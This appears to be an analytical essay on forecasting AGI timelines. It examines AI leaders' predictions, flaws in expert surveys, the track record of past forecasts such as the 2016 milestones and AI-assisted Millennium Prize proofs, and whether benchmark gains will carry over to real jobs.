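The founders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed a very demanding test: whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", which is an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. He provisionally puts the chance of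 reaching it before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

Unlike outsiders, both men know about unreleased models. They also lead a company that competes for staff, customers and computing power, and it benefits when people believe that AGI is near. That is a reason to discount their dates, though perhaps not by much. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, and that what they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

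In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks lasting weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written more cautiously that such AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. OpenAI aims to automate AI research by March 2028, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the date could be quite wrong.

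In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. He thought AI of this kind was more likely than not within ten years, but his main objection was that Anthropic's date required progress far above the trend. He worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and concluded that AI would have to automate research engineering almost completely by December 2026. METR's trend pointed to a horizon of only 16 hours by then.

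Greenblatt considered several ways in which progress might outrun the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers ten times faster would make AI progress only about 70% faster, because research needs more than engineering. A breakthrough could also speed up progress, but he thought that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend come about once a decade. He also expected delays after AI passed METR's tests, because work inside a company is messier than the test tasks, and automating it fully means beating the best engineers at the hardest problems. Getting from automated engineering to powerful AI might then take another one to four years.

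Progress in 2026 was faster than he expected. By February, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours; the trend had implied 16 by December. He had expected AI to make engineers about 1.75 times as productive by the end of the year, but METR's figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's *overall* progress about 1.7 times as fast. By his conversion, that would require engineers to be ten times as productive, unless AI was also helping a lot with the rest of the research.

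Even so, Anthropic's date looks too early. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and, while uncertain, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Greenblatt had written that if AI progress kept up with Anthropic's forecast until June 2026, he would raise his estimate from 6% to only about 15%. He will count the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, other scientific research that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs.

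## Whether survey answers show what experts believe

People who expect AGI fairly soon can cite the 2023 survey's median date for HLMI, 2047, while people who expect a long wait can cite its median for FAOL, 2116. Neither date means much unless the researchers who answered had reasonably settled opinions.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have held much the same views.

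The gap appears even with a single occupation. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, notes that the 2016 respondents expected machines to be capable of automating AI research in about 2104, more than 40 years after their date for HLMI. HLMI already includes AI research, since human workers do it. In 2023, respondents again gave later dates for automating the work of surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI.

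Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possibility is a pure framing effect, in which respondents gave different dates for the same event because the wording differed. In that case at least one of the 2023 dates is wrong by about 35 years or more, and nothing in the survey shows which. A reader could then give the two questions equal weight. A constant yearly chance of arrival fits the published 10% and 50% dates for both milestones quite well, so the averaged chance that the event has *not* happened after t years is roughly

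½ × 0.5^(t/24) + ½ × 0.5^(t/93)

This falls to 50% after 44 years, which moves the headline date from 2047 to about 2067.

Respondents may also have read "task" as something short and well defined, such as translating a page, and "occupation" as including deciding what needs doing, dealing with clients and answering for the result. Both dates could then be sincere, but 2047 would be the date for something less than HLMI as the survey defines it.

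Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL date may allow for wars and other disasters, but this can't explain much of the gap. Drawing a straight line between the published dates gives a 30% chance of HLMI by 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL. For disruption alone to lower the chance from 30% to 10%, respondents would have to expect a two-in-three chance of a major disruption within 14 years.

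The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Respondents reached the FAOL question just after naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they were unlikely to give an earlier date for the automation of all jobs. Thinking about a hard job may have corrected a hasty answer, in which case 2047 is too early. Or it may have made people dwell on obstacles and forget how much other machines could help, which would make 2116 too late.

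Karnofsky takes the inconsistencies as a sign that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions". He found the HLMI dates consistent with his own forecasts but "potentially not very informative".

### A panel that expected AGI and more jobs

Ajeya Cotra saw a similar inconsistency on a panel at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024. The newspaper's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024) describes the panellists as "leading voices in A.I.", including experts on safety, investing and policy. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. She recalls that seven of the ten panellists, not including her, thought so. A little later, eight of the ten, again not including her, said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years.

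If those counts are right, at least six of the other nine panellists gave both answers. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, since employers might be slow to adopt AGI, or customers might pay extra for human service. But when Cotra questioned some of the panellists, they instead backed away from the definition, asking what AGI really means and suggesting that we more or less have it already. She thinks venture capitalists tend to use the term for something much milder than the moderator had described.

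This is one person's memory of a show of hands, and few of the panellists were AI researchers of the kind Grace surveys. Still, the panel shows something the surveys can't, because the same people gave both answers and then had to explain them, whereas Grace's HLMI and FAOL answers came from different people. If researchers also soften a demanding definition as they answer, then 2047 is partly a forecast of when very impressive products will arrive. A follow-up question about consequences, such as what would happen to jobs, would help show whether they do.

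### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of the question also affects the HLMI date. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 875 people for the years by which HLMI would reach set probabilities, and the aggregate median was 17 years away. They asked another 837 people for the probability of HLMI by set years, and the aggregate median was 34 years away. The published figure of 24 years combines the two groups. Asking for probabilities by set years also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

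If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a median of 17 years implies a 56% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and a median of 34 years implies 33%. So whether researchers thought HLMI more likely than not by 2043 depends on which form of the question they saw.

Respondents asked for the year in which the probability of HLMI reaches 90% may assume that it will arrive and then look for a plausible date. If they are asked instead for the probability of HLMI within ten years, they can easily answer "unlikely" and enter a small number. These are guesses about respondents' thinking, and neither form of the question is clearly better.

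The 17-year difference between the forms is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it doesn't explain the drop, because both surveys used both forms and the date moved significantly earlier among respondents given the same form. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations have changed than of the year they expect.

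Small probabilities raise a separate doubt, because a respondent who says 10% may mean only "unlikely". This matters for the widely quoted 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also says that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Her reply is a good answer to the idea that respondents who say 10% mean a tiny number, but it doesn't show that they can tell 10% from 4%, a difference that matters a lot to anyone planning for the next few years.

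### The 85% who did not reply

Grace considers the 2023 response rate of 15% broadly typical or better for such a survey. A 2003 analysis by Hamilton found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, and put the expected rate at around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. But a typical response rate doesn't make the sample representative, because the people who replied may have expected HLMI earlier or later than those who didn't.

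To check whether respondents differed from non-respondents, Grace and colleagues looked up public details about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

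Most of these traits had no significant association with respondents' views on HLMI. The exception for dates was that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up 39% of the respondents who gave a region. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share is about 46%, and correcting for this would make the HLMI date less than a year earlier.

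A common worry is that people with strong views on AI's future filled in the survey while everyone else ignored it. The invitation gave only a vague description of the subject, and 95% of those who started answering reached the end. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Suppose that all of them were certain it would come by 2047. Without them, the average probability for that year would fall only from 50% to 46%:

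(50 − 7.6) / (100 − 7.6) = 46%

Enthusiasts alone therefore can't have produced the date. A milder bias among the other 92% is harder to rule out, because public records show where people work but not when they expect high-level machine intelligence.

The possible effect of such a bias depends on how divided researchers are. Ana and Ben, the two invented respondents with medians of 10 and 100 years, have a combined median of 26 years. If people like Ana are twice as likely to reply as people like Ben, a sample with equal numbers of each comes from a population with two Bens for every Ana, and the true median is 57 years. If people like Ben are twice as likely to reply, the true median is 16 years. Real opinions are less polarized than this, and the invitation gave people with different views little reason to reply at such different rates. But the example shows that a response rate near 15%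 cannot rule out an error of several years.

In the 2024 survey, Grace included a link where people who declined could give their reasons. Only 12 people used it, and two of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she lists non-response among the survey's serious limitations, though she finds it implausible that the remaining bias substantially affects the results. Her most detailed defence concerns the answers on extinction risk, where the median stayed at 5% among people who had hardly thought about the social impacts of such AI. This result is reassuring about the risk figures, but it doesn't directly test the forecast dates.

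### How much averaging can repair

Individual forecasts of HLMI differ so widely that most must be far from the truth. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be good. In the classic case, which Karnofsky quotes, about 800 people at a fair in 1906 guessed the weight of a slaughtered ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone shares. If b is the shared error, σ the spread of individual errors and n the number of people, the typical error of the average is

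√(b² + σ²/n)

Assuming a spread of 40 years in individual answers, individual errors add about one year of error to the result of a survey of 1,714 people. Error that respondents share does not shrink as more people answer. The two forms of the HLMI question gave medians 17 years apart, so at least one median must be off from the best estimate by 8.5 years or more. A larger survey with the same questions would therefore do little to make the estimate more accurate.

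The choice of gamma curves probably affects the HLMI date much less than the FAOL date. The group that gave probabilities for HLMI had a median of 34 years, which is within the 40 years its questions covered.

Gamma curves always rise to 100% eventually. A respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 20% within 40 may believe that it will probably never arrive, but the fitted curve implies certainty that it will. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids this problem by asking separately whether AGI will arrive before 2100.

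Other ways of combining answers can give quite different dates, especially if opinion is split. The table adds a third invented respondent, Dee, whose curve has the same shape as the others' and a median of 30 years.

| Method | Ana and Ben | Ana, Ben and Dee |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities for each year | 26 years | 28 years |
| Average the medians | 55 years | 47 years |
| Average the medians on a logarithmic scale | 32 years | 31 years |

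Averaging the medians works badly when some people answer "never". If a third person's "never" is recorded as 100 million years, as in Grace's data, the average of the three medians becomes 33 million years. Averaging on a logarithmic scale still gives about 4,600 years. Averaging the probabilities is therefore a reasonable choice, though few respondents may hold the date it gives. The drop between 2022 and 2023 depends less on this choice, because it also appeared when Grace and colleagues left out the most extreme answers.

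### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

Karnofsky argues that there is "no 'field' of experts devoted to studying" when transformative AI will arrive. The reports behind his forecasts drew on neuroscience, growth economics, history and probability as well as AI, and no job or credential covers all of these. He compares forecasting AI to predicting an election, which differs from studying how governments and voters interact.

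Karnofsky also objects to relying only on AI researchers. He compares it to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have part of the relevant knowledge, he argues, but building a technology is different from predicting its course. Even their technical judgments vary greatly, and he has often seen one researcher call a new result huge while another dismissed it as minor.

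Grace concedes much of this. She and her colleagues write that experts often forecast poorly even in their own subject, and in the FAQ she calls their predictions "inconsistent and unreliable". Besides arguing that governments have to guess anyway, she gives another reason for asking researchers. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, and a survey can show that this is false. Researchers are the right people to ask about their own views, but they are only one group of informed guessers about when HLMI will arrive.

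How close people are to the technology may affect what they expect of it. *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic's survey of August 2026, compares 1,334 of the company's staff with 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%.

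Part of that difference comes from the respondents' jobs. A programmer can expect AI to take over more of their job than a nurse can, even if both expect the same progress in AI. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because it asks everyone about the same event, and the staff's figure was still much higher, at 91% to 39%.

Experience with AI may explain some of the remaining gap. Sacher and colleagues report that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of US adults said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace, where by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The staff may be seeing effects that will reach other workers later, or they may be generalizing from a company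 that has arranged its work around AI. They also chose to work there, and the survey can't separate what they have learned from what they believed when they joined.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. This makes their answers more coherent than those of Cotra's panel. Anthropic's economists then put each person's answers into a model of the economy. The median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% based on US adults' answers and 17.1% based on staff's. Even the lower figure is more than twice the usual rate in rich countries, which is about 2%. But these growth rates, like the year 2047, come from a calculation, and it isn't clear that the respondents would endorse them.

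### A survey that would settle more

Grace's team could find the cause of the gap between HLMI and FAOL by varying three features of the questions independently. Some respondents would see the word "task" and others "occupation". Half of each group would be told to assume no disruption. Within each of those halves, half would answer questions about particular jobs first. The 2023 survey collected 2,488 usable answers on the two milestones, enough for about 311 people for each of the eight versions.

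Respondents should then answer the other question too, see both of their dates and have a chance to revise them. If most people moved their FAOL date towards 2047, that would be good evidence that the later date was an accident of wording. If they moved their HLMI date towards 2116, the usual headline date would be much too early. For the two forms of the timing question, researchers could likewise draw each person's curve on the screen and ask whether it looks right. Respondents should also give a separate estimate of the chance that the milestone never arrives.

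To check for non-response bias, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. The best check would be to pick a few hundred names at random from the full list and try every reasonable way to get an answer from them, including a two-question survey for people short of time. If 70% of them answered and gave about the same HLMI date as the main sample, the remaining 30% would have to hold very different views to change the result much.

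Testing whether AI researchers are good at forecasting AI would take a few years. Grace's team would have to survey the same researchers every year and include questions that resolve within months, as the forecasting panels do. The team could then compare the dates that the better forecasters gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with the dates everyone else gave. If the two groups gave the same date, a good short-term record would be no reason to prefer one researcher's timeline to another's.

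## How earlier forecasts have turned out

People who doubt that AGI will arrive soon often cite the 1960s, when some leading researchers expected machines to match people within about twenty years. Those who expect it soon cite the years since 2021, when AI passed many tests well before forecasters expected.

### The hype of 1956 to 1973

The most quoted early forecasts come from founders of the field. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1967, Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

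Luke Muehlhauser reviewed earlier predictions for Open Philanthropy in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. For example, the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference wrote in their proposal that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more problems in a summer, but in some retellings they expected to solve AI in that time. Muehlhauser also found that the next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to narrow problems.

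Researchers of the time disagreed more than the famous quotations suggest. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 computer scientists, whose median estimate for human-level AI was 50 years. That was also too early, but it was much longer than Simon's twenty years. The period shows that brilliant insiders can be badly overconfident, but it is weaker evidence that the whole field was.

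Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once thought that anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. In a 2023 interview, which Cotra and Piper quote on Planned Obsolescence, he said the speed of recent progress had caught him completely off guard.

### The 2016 forecasts after ten years

Some of the forecasts in Grace's first survey can now be checked. The forecasts in the table are from 2016, except the last, which is from 2023.

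| Milestone | Even chance by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Reached, probably on time |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not reached; driverless trucks work on a few routes |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | Not reached |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No clear case |
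| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Reached by late 2025 |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | Not reached |
| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Largely reached in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023 survey) | Reached in September 2026 |

Several of these grades are judgment calls. Grace and colleagues' milestone for top-journal theorems required AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. AI has now settled many open questions, but people posed most of them.

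The forecast dates were about right or a little too late for language, and decades too late for mathematics. Most of the forecasts for physical jobs are still unresolved. The one for truck driving is the closest to proving too early. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave automated truck driving an even chance within ten years, or by 2026.

The same page lists the 2016 answers on when the job of AI researcher would be automated. Among people who gave probabilities for set periods, the median was 0% within 10 years, 1% within 20 and 10% within 50. The 0% forecast has held up so far. But Cotra gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation in 2026 alone, so she, like many other current forecasters, would consider 1% by 2036 far too low.

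### Why the second survey looked worse than the first

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the first two surveys on 32 tasks. He found the 2016 forecasts remarkably good. Six milestones had come earlier than expected, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one, beating the best people at the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside the range that respondents thought 90% likely.

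Alexander was especially impressed that respondents had predicted AI would write good school essays in 2023, the year he thought it happened. He used the median of individual answers, but the published aggregate forecast for the same task was 2026. The prediction was therefore either exactly right or three years too late, depending on how the answers are summarized.

The 2022 survey did much worse on the same tasks. Nine milestones had come early and none late or on time. For eight of the nine, respondents had thought there was less than a 10% chance of AI succeeding so soon. AI could already do some of the tasks when the survey was taken. An AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. But ChatGPT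 achieved five more of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

The count of nine to nothing exaggerates the failure, because Alexander graded the survey within about a year. Almost any milestone AI had reached by then was bound to be earlier than forecast, while a forecast for 2027 could not yet be shown to be too optimistic. The survey still does poorly on a fairer test that uses all 32 tasks. If respondents had judged their uncertainty well, AI would reach about 10% of the tasks, or roughly three, before the dates by which they gave it a 10% chance of doing so. It had already reached eight.

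Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of a given difficulty, whatever the current date. He compares this to Platt's law, a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If people say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the event happens in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though both used the same method. Respondents who used only this method would have moved their predicted dates six years later between the surveys, while those who reasoned consistently and learned nothing new would have kept the same dates. The median shift was three years.

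Three dates moved far in the other direction. The forecast for proving top-journal theorems became 29 years earlier, for winning the Putnam contest 24 years earlier, and for writing a bestseller 14 years earlier. Alexander says the questions were worded the same in both surveys. But Grace and colleagues report minor edits to some task descriptions between 2016 and 2022 to keep them accurate, so new wording may explain part of the movement in some dates. The later respondents were closer to the truth on at least the two mathematical tasks.

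### A Millennium Prize problem 24 years early

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematical questions, the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. In 2023, respondents to Grace's survey estimated when AI could solve one of a list of such long-standing problems "without more input from humans". Their aggregate forecast was 27 years, or 2050.

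On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 autonomous agents directed by the company's mathematicians. They found that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down in finite time.

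A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The 1859 hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several programs checked the reasoning.

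The Riemann proof is more famous but matches the survey question less well. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, which is a lot of human input. The Navier–Stokes agents came closer to working alone, and OpenAI obtained most of the hundreds of results it released in October from a single prompt each. Someone who reads "without more input" very strictly could still dispute that the milestone was reached in September, but could hardly deny that 2050 was much too late.

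A median of 2050 left some room for an early success. If the yearly chance were constant, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply a chance within three years of

1 − 0.5^(3/27) = 7%

Events with a 7% chance do happen. This one is harder to excuse as bad luck because other forecasts missed in the same direction:

- The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, as Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.
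- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Its question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which takes extra time.
- The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

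Williams also reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that an AI or a person would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The forecast covered only a short period, and the superforecasters already knew about Navier–Stokes.

### What superforecasters and experts missed

Forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do on smaller mathematics tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI's June 2022 scores on two tests. MATH consists of high-school competition problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects.

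| Test | Best score in 2021 | Superforecasters' prediction for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The superforecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. The 50% score came from a single paper published one day before the deadline, so the forecasters would have looked far more accurate if the contest had ended two days earlier. Steinhardt's forecasts improved with practice, and both results for July 2023 fell near the middle of the ranges he predicted.

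Of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and these covered weapons and energy as well as AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI but expected too much from climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about all technology.

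The largest published miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. These forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Both scores are very poor, although the experts had given the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had.

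Participants also forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, and both groups put it between about $100 million and $180 million. Stanford's *AI Index* later estimated that Google had spent $191 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra, which it announced in 2023. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post on these forecasts pointed out that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. Discussion brought the two groups closer together but made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

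Metaculus has a better record, though it has done less well on AI than on questions overall. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions, perhaps only because the AI questions were harder.

### Cotra's predictions for 2025 and 2026

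In December 2024, Cotra recorded her forecasts for 2025 in a survey by the forecasting group Sage, and she scored them a year later on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated AI's performance on nearly every test. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score rose from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her prediction.

Her revenue forecast was much too low. She expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She suspects that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. With that starting figure, her predicted growth rate would have given $24 billion, which is still too low but by a more ordinary margin.

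These errors are the reverse of the common expectation that AI's abilities will grow quickly and its use slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He gives the example of driverless cars, which must satisfy regulators in one city after another. Software that companies can buy online faces fewer such delays, which may be why revenue grew so fast.

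Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for 2026 is hard to score. In February, she considered it much too low and suggested 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, but it comes from harder tasks than the ones she had in mind, so her 24-hour forecast was too low by an unknown amount.

She also predicted that the best score on Epoch AI's index of many tests would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. Epoch reported a record of 174 in November, so her forecast was too low.

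Cotra also made ten less formal predictions, which she checked in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five areas, she had named a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance.

| Area | 80% task | Position in August | 20% task | Position in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
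| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

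Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. With more than four months left, it had completed about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but the mathematics paper is disputed because several people doubted that AI could explain these results well enough for a journal.

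Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones in her forecast 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She relied heavily on two AI models to find and judge the evidence. She didn't think the faster pace should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the automation of AI research. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

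### The first year of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, contains unusually specific predictions. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the events it described were on schedule. Both men were grading a scenario they had helped write, though their main estimate was unfavorable to it.

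The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take

23 / 0.65 = 35 months

which gives March 2028. So a scenario that many readers dismissed as fantasy was about a year too early by this measure. Even that conclusion may not last. By November the group again thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, as in the original scenario.

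### What such a record can show

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in language and mathematics, but correcting their AGI dates by the same factor gives wrong results. Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium problem, and it took just under three, so their estimate was about nine times too long. Dividing their 24-year estimate for HLMI by nine gives a date in mid-2026, and HLMI has not arrived. A correction based on forecasts about truck driving would leave the HLMI date unchanged or move it later.

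HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The date when AI can do every task depends on the last task it masters, so AI can master most tasks decades earlier than forecast without changing that date. Forecasters also know little about which task will be last. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the milestones and the order in which it did.

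The many milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast are also less independent than they look. Better language models helped AI to write essays, answer questions and explain its moves in games, so a forecaster who underestimated language models would have predicted all of these too late. Ten such errors may amount to two or three separate pieces of evidence. They are still good evidence against any long timeline that assumed language models would soon stop improving.

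Every forecast of AGI itself whose date has passed has failed, because AGI hasn't arrived. Until it does, only short timelines can be shown to be wrong, even if long ones are much further from the truth. For example, a 1965 forecast of AGI in 1985 would already have failed, but we couldn't yet judge a forecast of 2165. Past failures are therefore weak evidence about whether today's short timelines are too short. It is more useful to ask how many well-informed people made the failed forecasts and how confident they were, which is why Muehlhauser's correction matters.

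People who expect AGI late can make their views easier to test by predicting what AI will still be unable to do in two or five years. Cotra's harder tasks are predictions of this kind, and the one about the wedding looks safe for 2026. Respondents to the 2016 survey made a longer-range prediction, giving a 1% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job by 2036.

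## Whether success on measured tasks will carry over to all work

AI's progress in mathematics has beaten forecasts by decades, but AI still can't do the whole job of a truck driver, a shop assistant or a surgeon. Anyone who extends the trends in coding and mathematics to AGI assumes that AI's success will spread to other kinds of work. Many people who reject those extrapolations doubt that it will, or think it will happen slowly.

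### The debate over a speed limit

In April 2025, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, debated whether the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. Narayanan thinks it does. He argues that an AI that books travel has to encounter real failures to learn how to handle them. Gathering that experience takes time, and people are reluctant to let an unfinished system practise on them. He expects much of the learning to happen inside real organisations.

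Narayanan also distinguishes tasks by how much harm a mistake does. If an AI research tool writes a bad paragraph, the reader can ignore it, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the money. He thinks this helps explain why the research tools of 2025 were more useful than the shopping agents.

Cotra thought AI companies might get around the limit by training AI on code, games and simulations, where it can easily get a lot of practice. An AI that has played video games ten million times might then need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work, instead of ten million. She also thought reliability could improve suddenly, because AI was still worse than people at noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples, and these skills affect everything else it does.

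A simple calculation shows why noticing mistakes could be so important. If a task has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of making no mistakes is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

If it learns to catch and fix nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of finishing with none left uncorrected is

0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%

One new skill could therefore make AI reliable at many jobs at once. But the calculation assumes that the AI can undo a mistake after noticing it. This is usually possible when the mistake is in code, but a payment often can't be reversed.

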